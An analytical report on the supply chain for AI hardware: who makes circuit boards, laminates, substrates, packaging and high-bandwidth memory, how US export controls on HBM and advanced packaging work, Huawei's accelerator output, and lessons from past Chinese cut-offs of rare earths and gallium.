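Board makers build to each customer's design and keep few finished boards that another customer could use. Victory Giant Technology calls its products "highly customized" and says it usually joins a customer's project at the start of the product's life. A second supplier needs the design files, its own adjustments for layer shrinkage, and the buyer's approval of its laminate, its process and the factory it will use.

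Even a small change of laminate can require a new design. A wire's impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a travelling signal, has to match that of the chips at each end, or part of the signal reflects back. Impedance varies roughly with 1/√Dk, where Dk is the laminate's dielectric constant, so replacing a laminate with a Dk of 3.2 by one of 3.5 lowers the impedance by about 4%. Tom's Hardware gives the tolerance on the Kyber midplane as 5%, which would leave almost no room for manufacturing variation. The designer could restore the match by changing the wire width or insulation thickness, but the new version would need testing.

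Reliability tests add weeks. One common test holds a board in hot, humid air with a voltage across it to see whether copper grows along the glass fibres and causes a short circuit. It typically takes 500 to 1,000 hours (three to six weeks). The engineer Jan Pedersen, writing for I-Connect007 (2026) in November, advised buyers to gather evidence on substitute laminates before they urgently need one. NCAB Group's *PCB supply chain outlook* (2026) also urges customers to approve alternatives. NCAB sells boards and benefits when customers accept whatever material is available, but the advice is sound for any buyer who can afford the tests.

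Suppliers rarely publish how long the whole approval takes. One Chinese board maker that already supplied AI companies told investors that a customer had certified its HDI board with nine build-up stages "within only 90 days", which suggests that most approvals take longer. Liao estimates that a new factory starts producing usable output several quarters after construction ends, because the maker must tune its process, produce samples, pass qualification and raise its yield. Gao reports that WUS, another Chinese maker, expected to need 18 to 24 months to reach a yield of about 90% at new sites in Thailand. WUS already knew how to make the boards, and Gao attributes the delay to a shortage of trained staff.

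Nvidia keeps its suppliers for a long time. Nvidia's *How the World's Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026) names the Taiwanese board and substrate maker Unimicron among its partners and says some relationships go back more than two decades. The article is promotional, but Gao also says that Unimicron has developed its processes alongside Nvidia and TSMC for over ten years.

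Yet a newcomer can take a large share of the market quickly, as Victory Giant did. Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy cited in the prospectus, estimates that the company's share of the market for AI and high-performance computing boards rose from 1.7% in 2024 to 13.8% in the first half of 2025. Victory Giant had been running HDI lines since 2019. Buyers facing a cut-off could therefore move orders within about a year to a maker that already has the equipment, skills and some spare capacity, but would wait much longer for one that still has to build a factory.

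## Production and trade figures: where the parts are made

The part determines whether a buyer who loses a supplier can find another factory already making it, and in which country. China makes most circuit boards, Taiwan does most advanced packaging, Japanese companies supply the key materials, and South Korean companies lead in high-bandwidth memory.

The figures come from several counts that were not designed to be combined. The broadest is *Chained to China*, a chapter of the November 2025 report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the risks of trade with China. For materials, I-Connect007 reports estimates by the Taiwan Printed Circuit Association and ITRI, a Taiwanese research institute. The evidence on packaging, memory and substrates is thinner. The Machine Behind AI's *Advanced Packaging & IC Substrates*, part of an online guide to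 the industry, names the leading companies but does not date its market shares. DIGITIMES's *Global Expansion of 2.5D/3D Packaging* (2026) describes an industry centred in Taiwan that is now spreading to other countries.

### Who leads in each part

| Part | Leading places and companies | Share | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan (TSMC) | Most capacity; no percentage given | 2026 | The Machine Behind AI, DIGITIMES |
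| Packaging and test, all kinds | China; United States | 30%; 4% | 2022 | Commission |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung); United States (Micron) | SK Hynix leads; no percentage given | 2026 | The Machine Behind AI |
| Package substrates | Taiwan (Unimicron, Nan Ya); Japan (Ibiden, Shinko); Austria (AT&S) | Unimicron 22%, Ibiden 19%, AT&S 16%, Nan Ya 14%, Shinko 12% | Undated | The Machine Behind AI |
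| Build-up film | Japan (Ajinomoto) | 97.1% | 2025 | I-Connect007 |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Japanese companies | Over 70% | 2025 | I-Connect007 |
| Very smooth copper foil | Japanese companies; Taiwan (Co-Tech) | Over 60%; 10.3% | 2025 | I-Connect007 |
| Circuit boards, all kinds | China | 51–55% | 2023 | Commission |
| Circuit boards, all kinds | United States | 4% | 2025 | Schild |
| HDI boards | China | 67% | 2023 | Commission |

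These industries depend on one another. TSMC's packages hold South Korean memory and sit on substrates built from Japanese film. A Chinese factory that makes boards for AI servers needs very smooth copper foil, most of which comes from Japanese companies. The United States has Micron, the third maker of high-bandwidth memory, but little of anything else in the table. Schild puts the US share of substrates below 1%.

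The substrate shares are the least reliable numbers here. They add up to 83%, but the same guide says these five companies make about 74% of the total, so some of the figures probably come from different years or different ways of counting. On either total, Taiwanese and Japanese companies each have roughly a third of the market. The guide also calls Ajinomoto the only maker of build-up film, but the Taiwanese estimate gives other makers 2.9%. Such small rivals could not replace Ajinomoto soon, but a buyer looking for another supplier could approach them.

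China's 30% share of packaging and test capacity includes every kind of chip, and most chips need only simple packages. A country can have a large share of that total but very little capacity to join a processor to stacked memory. Outside Taiwan, companies are adding advanced packaging capacity in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia, according to DIGITIMES.

### How large the board market is

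The research firm Prismark expects circuit board sales of nearly $96 billion in 2026, up 12.5% from 2025, according to CNBC's story on EMSNow. I-Connect007's *AI Reshapes the Industry Landscape* gives $105.2 billion, up 13.9%, and Custer Consulting Group (2026) gives $112 billion, up from $98 billion. The growth rates are similar but the 2025 totals differ, which suggests that the three sources count different products or companies.

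The lowest figure, $81.4 billion, comes from Frost & Sullivan in Victory Giant Technology's prospectus. It assumes growth of less than 5% and is probably out of date. Although the prospectus appeared in April 2026, its figure for 2025 is still a forecast.

Because the totals differ, a 4% American share would be worth about $3.3 billion in 2026 on the lowest estimate and $4.5 billion on the highest.

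Estimates of China's share also vary by source, but all are above half. Custer Consulting Group puts it at 59% of revenue, with South Korea at 11%, Taiwan at 10% and Japan at about 7%. Schild told the Commission in June 2025 that China made more than 50% of the world's boards, and a year later he told CNBC that it made six in ten. The increase may be real, or he may have used a different estimate.

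### What the shares measure

Some shares are based on value and others on area, and the two can differ widely. In 2025, HDI boards made up about 6% of the area that Victory Giant Technology sold but 38.5% of its revenue. Its simplest boards, with one or two layers, sold for an average of RMB 622 per square metre, compared with RMB 13,475 for HDI. At those prices, if one country made 90 square metres of the simple board and another made 10 square metres of HDI, the first would have 90% of output by area but only 29% by value.

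Shares of the total board market by value can still mislead about boards for AI. Frost & Sullivan estimates that boards for AI and high-performance computing brought in $6.0 billion in 2024, or 8% of the $75.0 billion total. China could therefore make half of all boards while making almost none, or nearly all, of the boards for AI. The 67% figure for HDI is more relevant, but the Commission's definition of HDI includes boards for products ranging from AI hardware to fitness watches.

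China's share is much smaller when counted by owner instead of by factory location. The Commission cites an estimate by the Taiwanese association and ITRI that foreign-invested companies made two fifths of China's boards in 2023. Chinese-funded companies had 30.5% of the world market, and two of the ten largest board makers were Chinese. The industry analyst Hayao Nakahara estimated a similar split for 2021, with Chinese companies making 60% of the boards produced in China, Taiwanese-owned companies 29%, and Austrian, American, Japanese and South-East Asian firms most of the rest.

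Taiwan's share of circuit board production is larger when plants are counted by who owns them rather than where they are. If Taiwanese companies still make 29% of China's boards, and China makes about half of the world's, their Chinese plants make roughly 15% of world output. With the 10% made in Taiwan, Taiwanese companies make about a quarter of the total, not counting their plants in other countries. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from different years. Location matters more for export controls, because a government can stop shipments from any factory on its territory. But a foreign owner that loses its Chinese plants still has engineers, customers and designs to use elsewhere, so ownership matters more for rebuilding.

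Laminate figures overlap in the same way. According to the Commission, China produces over 75% of the world's copper-clad laminate. I-Connect007 reports that Taiwanese companies have 37.4% of the market, and that one firm, Elite Material, holds half of that share. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so if they describe the same market, plants in China owned by Taiwanese companies must make at least 12% of the world's laminate.

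China mostly makes the cheaper grades of laminate. The Commission puts its share of the high-speed and high-frequency grades, which AI servers need, at only 7%. That figure may cover only Chinese-owned companies, in which case the share made in China could be higher.

Chinese companies are also building abroad, so some of their output no longer counts as China's. Choi, Fitzgerald and colleagues examined 942 listed electronics manufacturers in *The Electronics Supply Chain Has Crossed an Inflection Point*, a study for the Boston Consulting Group. Among those headquartered in Greater China, the share with factories overseas rose from 12% in 2017 to 56%. The measure treats a company with one small foreign plant the same as one that has moved most of its production, so it doesn't show how much the foreign plants make. Victory Giant has plants in Thailand and Malaysia as well as in three Chinese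 cities.

### Whether nearly all AI boards come from China

CNBC reported that "nearly all AI circuit boards, for Nvidia and others, are made in China", but gave no figure or source. The Commission cites reports that Nvidia buys boards from Chinese producers, but notes that Nvidia has not published details of its suppliers and that outsiders cannot tell which of its processors use Chinese companies' boards. Nvidia names Unimicron as a partner, but this does not show which plant makes which board.

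According to company filings, Victory Giant's revenue from AI and high-performance computing rose from RMB 707 million in 2024 to RMB 8.3 billion (about $1.2 billion) in 2025. One customer accounted for 29.7% of the company's total revenue that year. The Bamboo Works' *PCB leader Victory Giant launches $2.2 billion Hong Kong IPO* cites media reports that describe Victory Giant as a key supplier to Nvidia.

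The prospectus also ranks the largest sellers of AI and high-performance computing boards in the first half of 2025, most of them under code letters. The top six were:

| Company | Headquarters | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Victory Giant | Mainland China | 13.8% |
| Company A | Mainland China | 5.3% |
| Company B | Mainland China | 5.3% |
| Company C | Mainland China | 4.6% |
| Company D | United States | 4.6% |
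| Company E | Mainland China | 3.6% |

The five mainland companies together had 32.6% of the market. The ten largest companies had 45%, so smaller sellers accounted for more than half. The ranking therefore doesn't support "nearly all" when companies are counted by ownership, although many of the smaller sellers may also be Chinese.

CNBC, however, wrote about where boards are made, and foreign companies also make AI boards in China. Company D's description fits TTM, which was founded in 1978 and trades on Nasdaq. Nearly three quarters of the boards from TTM's biggest standalone plant in China go into data centres, according to EMSNow.

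If mainland companies make 60% of China's AI boards, as they do of its boards in general, their 32.6% share of the world market means that roughly 54% of AI boards come from plants in China. Counting smaller mainland companies would raise this estimate, and excluding mainland companies' plants in South-East Asia would lower it. The ranking also includes boards for ordinary servers and network switches, so China's share of accelerator boards alone could be quite different.

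The filings therefore suggest that China probably produces at least half of the boards in this wider category. They neither confirm nor rule out that it produces "nearly all" of the narrower group that carry accelerators. Nvidia and the contractors that assemble its servers could resolve this by publishing how many boards they buy from each plant. Nvidia declined to comment for CNBC's story.

### Boards that arrive inside other products

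American trade statistics record bare boards, which US factories buy and fit with components. According to the Commission, the United States imported $786 million of them from China in 2024, or 30.3% of all its bare-board imports. China's share was 46% in 2018, when the United States began putting tariffs on most Chinese boards. Taiwan now supplies almost as much, at 29.2%, followed by Japan (6.5%), South Korea (5.5%), Canada (5.3%) and Thailand (4.1%).

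The Commission's figures imply total bare-board imports of about $2.6 billion. American factories made roughly another $3 billion of boards, an estimate based on 4% of Frost & Sullivan's world total for 2024. Ignoring exports, direct imports from China made up about 14% of the bare boards available in the United States.

Far more Chinese boards enter the United States inside finished electronics than as bare boards. The United States imported $140.5 billion of electronic products from China in 2024, which was 20.9% of its electronics imports and about 180 times the value of the bare boards. The Commission found no ready estimate of how many of these products contain Chinese boards, though it expects the number to be substantial.

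US electronics imports totaled about $670 billion. If boards made up 2% of that value, an invented figure used here only to show the possible scale, the country would have imported some $13 billion of boards inside other products. If China made slightly over half of them, as it does of the world's boards, its share would be around $7 billion, or nine times its direct sales.

Products from other countries can contain Chinese boards too. Victory Giant Technology earned less than 5% of its 2025 revenue in the United States, but 25.5% in Taiwan and 16.8% in Vietnam. Its sales to Taiwan rose from RMB 334 million to RMB 4.9 billion in one year, as its AI business grew rapidly. Hon Hai and Wistron, which assemble Nvidia's products, are based in Taiwan, so many of these boards were probably for AI servers. US customs officers may record such a server as an import from Taiwan or Mexico, without recording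 where its boards came from.

Some boards count as exports before they leave China. Victory Giant earned 12.8% of its revenue from sales in special customs zones inside the country, which it classes as offshore. Factories in these zones can import materials duty-free and assemble products for export, so a board sold there might not leave China until it is part of a finished device.

Packaging has a similar problem, because US customs data largely show where a chip was finished. In the first half of 2025, Malaysia supplied 21.9% of US chip imports, Taiwan 21.8%, Thailand 9.7% and China 9.4%. The Commission points out that Malaysia and Thailand make few chips but package many. China's figure also includes foreign chips sent there for packaging. The Commission gives China's share by number of chips, so an accelerator counts the same as a part worth a few cents.

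### How the American share fell

The United States once made nearly 30% of the world's circuit boards, according to Schild, and now makes 4%. It had more than 2,000 board companies in 2000, but fewer than 145 fabricating operations remained by 2025. The Commission gives almost the same figures, but it drew on Schild's testimony and may not have an independent count.

American output fell by a smaller percentage than the American share of the world market, because the market grew over those years. If the market had stayed the same size, the drop in share from 30% to 4% would have meant an 87% cut in production. The drop in the number of companies also overstates the decline, because larger firms bought some of the smaller ones.

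Schild and the Commission largely agree on why board making moved to Asia. Electronics brands moved assembly there, where labour was cheaper, and board makers followed. China also offered subsidies for buildings and equipment, tax breaks, cheap loans and quick approvals for land. Its industrial parks put board makers next to laminate producers and assembly plants, which shortened deliveries. Schild's association has an interest in stressing subsidies, but the Commission lists them too, alongside wages, pressure to cut costs and closeness to materials.

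Suppliers left after their customers did. Schild says equipment makers now introduce their newest machines in China well before they do elsewhere, because most of the demand is there. The United States nearly lost its last copper foil plant in November 2024, when the plant's Japanese-owned operator, Denkai America, announced that it would close. An American buyer took over the plant, which now operates in South Carolina as Camden Copper. TTM told CNBC that losing the country's only copper foil supplier "would cripple the industry".

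The American companies that remain mostly make small batches of specialised boards for military, aerospace, medical and industrial customers. Schild estimates that defence accounts for about 40% of the business. At TTM's plant in Santa Ana, California, 71% of boards go into aerospace and defence products, while its large plant in China mostly does data-centre work. The board plants built in America in the past twenty years mainly serve their owners. SpaceX built one in Texas, for example, and the electrical equipment maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories built one in Idaho.

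Even the remaining 4% may overstate what American factories make. Schild says that some American board companies send commercial orders to Chinese factories and resell the boards at a profit. Others have the layers pressed in China and do only the final steps in the United States. A total based on company sales would include all of this work as American production.

The gap is wider for the high-density interconnect (HDI) boards that AI servers need. Only a handful of American companies can make them, and Schild says those companies do not make enough for an American build-out of AI.

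## US export controls on memory and packaging: the rules and their results

The US controls of October 2022 still allowed Chinese companies to buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in bulk. Huawei bought its supply abroad, mainly from Samsung, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The US restricted these sales in December 2024 and a month later issued a second rule, which relies on packaging firms to vouch for the chips they handle.

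### The December 2024 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) controls memory by its bandwidth density, which is how much data a stack can move each second divided by the area it covers:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ square millimetres

Exporting a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack to China requires a licence if its bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An early HBM2 stack moves 256 gigabytes a second and covers about 92 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.8. The density of HBM2E, the next version, is about 4.2, and that of HBM3 is nearly 7. Every stack in production in 2024 was over the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose density rather than total bandwidth so that designers could not avoid the rule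 by using more, smaller stacks.

Officials review license applications with a presumption of denial if the buyer is Chinese. The rule also covers Chinese companies' operations abroad, so Huawei cannot legally buy the memory through a subsidiary in Vietnam. It applies to Samsung and SK Hynix under the foreign direct product rule because both make their memory on American machines.

An exception covers stacks with a density below 3.3, which in practice means HBM2. An American or allied supplier can sell these without a licence if it ships them straight to the packaging plant and the finished product stays below the limits for AI chips. If the packaging firm is not American or allied, it must send the finished packages back to the supplier, which counts the stacks inside. A discrepancy of more than 1% halts further shipments until the supplier can explain it. In the rule, 3.3 is the ceiling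 for this exception, although CSIS gives it as the threshold for the main control.

The rule covers only memory sold separately. Once a company has packaged the memory with a processor, the limits on processors apply instead. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, which contains HBM, to China until the US government required a licence in April 2025.

The same rule controls machines for etching through-silicon vias, the vertical wires in memory stacks and interposers. It applies to machines that can etch a hole at least ten times as deep as it is wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute, with less than 2% variation. A typical interposer hole, 100 micrometres deep and 10 wide, has exactly that ratio. The rule also covers machines that etch the back of a wafer to expose the finished wires. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing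 items* (2024) counts 24 types of equipment and three types of software in the new controls, and 140 additions to the Entity List.

Many of these machines are made abroad. For certain machines and buyers, the bureau now claims jurisdiction if a foreign machine contains even one chip made with American tools, and it tells exporters to presume that any chip meets this test. CSIS says this could in principle cover every chipmaking machine in the world. The rule exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from some of these requirements, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia.

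### The January 2025 rule

Huawei had also obtained processor dies from TSMC by ordering through other companies. A chip factory cannot always tell what a die is for, because a die that is unremarkable by itself may end up beside several others in a powerful package. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) deals with this by presuming that an advanced chip is restricted until someone the bureau trusts shows otherwise. It works as follows:

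1. The chip factory or packaging firm checks which process made the chip. The rule applies to logic chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below.
2. If the rule applies, the company must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre processor.
3. The presumption does not apply if the designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. It also does not apply to "authorized" designers, a temporary status for companies based in Taiwan or allied countries.
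4. For other designers, someone has to certify that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. This can be the chip factory, if it does the packaging itself outside China and other embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved packaging firms.
5. If nobody can certify this, the company must treat the chip as restricted and obtain a licence where one is required.

The company estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. At 90 million per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a single 300-square-millimetre die counts as 27 billion transistors and passes, but a package containing two of them counts as 54 billion and fails. Because the die is the same in both cases, the chip factory needs to find out from the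 packaging company how many dies go into each package.

No mainland Chinese company was on either original list, and companies headquartered there cannot join. Chinese designers can still order smaller chips from TSMC, such as phone processors, if an approved firm packages them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that this leaves more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

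The rule became stricter for designers on 13 April 2026. Until then, a designer in Taiwan or an allied country could be "authorized" by giving information to the chip factory, which would pass it on to the bureau. Since then, such designers have also had to apply for the approved list, and their temporary status ends 180 days after they apply. A company that applied on the day of the change would have needed approval by 10 October.

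In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, which had extended the licence requirement for advanced chips worldwide. The December 2024 rule also created a temporary licence, set to expire on 31 December 2026, that lets non-Chinese companies send HBM to plants in China for products used elsewhere. The January rule's transistor limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion from 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The newest US restriction, from November 2026, concerns overseas data centres rather than parts.

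### Stockpiling before the rules took effect

Chinese companies had nearly six months' warning of the December rule's HBM controls because the plans leaked, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. The bureau then gave companies until 31 December to comply.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. They say Samsung shipped 7 million of these between the announcement of the controls and the deadline, though they also describe the rush as lasting a whole quarter. Those 7 million stacks are more than half of the 13 million and would be enough for 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight stacks each.

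Huawei also received more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, by the same estimate. Each 910C needs two, so this was enough for about 1.45 million accelerators. IFP gives a lower figure of over two million dies. On either estimate, Huawei could keep building accelerators while SMIC learned to make the dies in quantity. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output at 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025.

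### What limits Chinese output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. It built up the estimate from the memory available for each model:

| Model | Memory | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
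| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Output nearly doubled from 2025, but all of the increase came from the 950PR, which probably has no HBM. Production of accelerators with HBM fell slightly, from about 800,000 to 750,000, and only 240,000 of the 750,000 use Chinese memory. Huawei avoided part of the control by accepting slower memory in the 950PR, which has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei sells the chip for processing prompts, which depends less on memory speed than generating answers does.

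Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Nvidia's 2026 output equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. These figures are based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI thinks the real gap is wider because Huawei's software is less mature.

Memory is now the tightest limit on Huawei's accelerator production. Patel and colleagues predicted this in September 2025, when they calculated that SMIC could make dies for several million accelerators a year. In *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres also expect China's existing lithography machines to print the 1.6 million dies that Huawei wants in 2026. They argue for tighter controls on those machines, but their estimate implies that the supply of dies is not limiting Huawei this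 year.

Huawei also appears to be short of HBM. In December 2026 it asked prospective buyers of its Ascend 960DT to supply their own, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). Patel and colleagues report that Chinese negotiators had earlier asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not on lithography.

China's leading memory maker, CXMT, has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a Reuters report from October that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to make 2.8 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones. It plans to begin production anyway. *CXMT to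 start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) attributes this to China's memory shortage and the limits on importing equipment.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high. Huawei is also working on its own design, with connections twice as wide as those of HBM4, and will describe it at a conference in February 2027. Presenting a design at a conference is still far from mass-producing it, however.

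As Chinese memory output grows, Huawei's weaker processors should limit its total computing power nearly as much as its shortage of memory does by 2028. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, Nvidia has 11 times as much usable HBM and gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a gap of about 100 times.

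Packaging has held Huawei back less than memory has, but it will become more important. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the 970, due in 2028, but Epoch AI expects better manufacturing to increase transistor density by only 20%, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package. The Chinese packaging firms JCET and Tongfu are adding capacity to stack memory and make its vertical wires. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and, as of September 2025, could still buy advanced machines for making these wires from Japan.

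### Which parts suit an export control

An export control is most useful when few companies make the item, those companies are in countries that will cooperate, the buyer cannot quickly find a substitute, and officials can stop shipments at the border. The entries below are judgements, and those for film, cloth and boards are based mainly on market shares.

| Item | Few suppliers? | In cooperating countries? | No quick substitute? | Enforceable at the border? |
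|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Yes | Mostly | Yes for the newest; partly for older ones | Yes |
| HBM | Yes | Yes, under US jurisdiction | Mostly | Weakly |
| Packaging tools | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Build-up film | Yes | If Japan agrees | Probably | Partly |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Yes | If Japan agrees | Partly | Weakly |
| Circuit boards | No | No | No | No useful export to stop |

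Lithography comes closest to meeting all four. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines and ships 90% of the older immersion type, according to Fedasiuk and Torres. The newest machines are hard to smuggle because they cost $150 million or more and have over 100,000 parts, and even the older ones need specialist maintenance about every six months. But China can still buy many of the older machines, and Chinese companies bought about 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024. SMIC makes advanced chips on such machines, though its 5-nanometre process costs an estimated 40% to 50% more than TSMC's.

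HBM's three major suppliers are in South Korea and the United States. CSIS suggests that South Korea's government may prefer to leave enforcement to Washington because adopting its own controls could provoke China. HBM is also easy to conceal because the stacks are tiny. If each of the 80,000 accelerators that Epoch AI attributes to smuggled memory used six stacks, the stacks would fill about 40 litres before protective packing, roughly the size of a cabin suitcase. Smugglers have also hidden memory inside other products. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme that supplied China with non-functional chips packaged with HBM.

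Packaging tools are harder to control. American, Japanese and Chinese companies all make etching machines, and a factory can often do the same work more slowly with an older tool. Customs officers can identify a machine, but they cannot tell whether it will make AI memory or ordinary chips.

Build-up film looks like a more promising target for controls, since Ajinomoto makes nearly all of it and smaller rivals could not soon replace that supply. Chinese substrate makers also could not stockpile the film for long, because its resin is only partly cured and typically keeps for only months. But ordinary computer processors use the same film, and Chinese substrate plants also serve foreign customers. Without checks on each buyer, a ban aimed at accelerators would disrupt supplies for those processors and customers too.

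Low-expansion glass cloth has more suppliers outside Japan and a much longer shelf life. Customs officers would also struggle to tell it from ordinary glass cloth without a test. For both materials, the decision would be mainly the Japanese government's, because the Japanese makers may fall outside US jurisdiction. Japan would lose the sales and face any retaliation, including Chinese controls on materials that its industry needs.

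US export controls on circuit boards would do little because China is the main producer. Washington can refuse to buy Chinese boards, but it has almost none of its own to withhold. It could try to block shipments of the very smooth copper foil and other materials that Chinese board makers import, but it would again need help from Japan, and also from Taiwan. Blocking those materials would also interrupt the supply of boards for American AI servers.

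### Whether to control more parts

Supporters of wider controls want to close the remaining routes to memory. CXMT was still not on the Entity List in September 2025. Patel and colleagues would add it and extend controls to the Chinese packaging firms that could do the same work, arguing that listing one company achieves little if another can take over the restricted step. IFP would also control any data-centre chip packaged with restricted HBM, or set a memory-bandwidth limit for AI chips in general.

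Fedasiuk and Torres would focus on lithography, which they consider the most important bottleneck and the hardest to replicate. They want Congress to restrict older machines based on what they can do rather than what the buyer says they are for, and to press the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing those already in China. They acknowledge that this would cause friction with the Dutch government. ASML's sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue.

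American toolmakers have warned for years about lost sales. In 2024 two California members of Congress wrote that some companies risked a "death spiral". Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala reply in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (2024) that the first two years of controls were among the best these companies had ever had. This is strong evidence against an immediate collapse but weaker evidence about the long run, because Chinese customers were buying early in case the rules became stricter, and some of those sales will not recur.

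The other common objection is that controls speed up China's replacement of foreign machines with its own. If the United States blocks the sale of an American machine, a rival from another country may take the order, or a Chinese rival may take it and use the revenue to improve. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala accept that rivals from other countries may take orders, and they advise against acting alone where a capable foreign competitor exists. They think Chinese toolmakers will take the market for simpler machines regardless of US policy, because the Chinese government subsidises them and pushes factories to buy from them. They recommend letting Western companies keep selling simple tools while allies jointly restrict the difficult ones.

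CXMT's experience fits both views. China was already investing heavily in its own memory before the HBM control, but a buyer that could get Samsung's stacks would have little reason to buy from a factory where most chips fail. The shortage gives CXMT customers while it learns to make HBM reliably. SemiAnalysis expects its HBM capacity to rise from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. If it does, the memory control will restrain Huawei less each year, and the limits on lithography will account for more of the remaining gap.

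## Past cut-offs: what they show about China's leverage

China could withhold a great many circuit boards, whereas the United States has few to withhold. China has not done so yet, so the best evidence about a board cut-off comes from other goods. In four cases since 2010, a political dispute stopped or sharply reduced trade in an industrial input. China imposed the restrictions in three of them, and in the fourth, over the chipmaker Nexperia, both sides withheld supplies.

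### Rare earths to Japan, 2010

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat and a Japanese coast guard ship collided near the disputed Senkaku Islands, and Japan detained the Chinese captain. China then stopped shipping Japan rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and polishing powders. Japan bought more than 90% of its supply from China. Chinese officials never announced a ban, and trade resumed within about two months, after Japan released the captain. The stoppage was too short to show how long Japanese factories could have run without the metals.

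Japan responded with a package of 100 billion yen ($1.2 billion) for foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and ways to use less. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, its dependence on China fell to about 60% over fifteen years. That is roughly two percentage points a year. China learned from the episode too. Smugglers had carried rare earths past its customs officers, so Beijing cut the number of producers from over 100 to six by 2016 and put the industry under state control. In 2020 it passed an export control law that resembles the American system.

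A new dispute has tested Japan's progress. In January 2026 China tightened controls on exports to Japan of "dual-use" goods (civilian and military), after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japanese forces might respond to an attack on Taiwan. Nikkei, the Japanese business newspaper, found that Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium alloy, a magnet material, in the first half of 2026, 82% less than in the same months of 2024. Imports of yttrium oxide, which coats parts of chipmaking machines, fell 74%, even though Japan was buying yttrium from 12 places besides China, up from three.

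Some of that fall dates from controls that China applied to all countries in 2025. But China's exports of the seven controlled rare earths to Japan fell 51% in the first half of 2026, compared with 16% worldwide, according to Japanese analysis cited by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Japan's drop from 90% to 60% was an average, and little had changed for the scarcest elements. A buyer of circuit boards could similarly move its simple boards out of China and mistake that for independence.

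The restrictions also affect circuit board makers, which drill with tungsten carbide bits. Japanese firms are among the main suppliers of these bits, and China's exports of unwrought tungsten to Japan fell 94.7% in August from a year earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026). Japan would have to weigh this kind of retaliation before joining an American control on build-up film or glass cloth.

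### Gallium and germanium, 2023

Gallium goes into radio, laser and power chips, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints. In August 2023, China began requiring export licences for both metals. Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls* reports that gallium shipments stopped at first, then returned close to their earlier volumes.

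In December 2024, one day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. It also claimed authority over re-exports through other countries, which CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* says was a first for Chinese controls.

American buyers kept getting gallium during China's ban, which applied for most of 2025. The US Geological Survey estimates that imports more than doubled that year and that the average price rose about 30% to $580 per kilogram (USGS (2026)). CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* gives two reasons for caution about such figures. One large supplier probably moves material back and forth between its Canadian and American plants, which inflates the trade data. An American company also reported that Chinese suppliers were mislabelling gallium and sending it through third countries.

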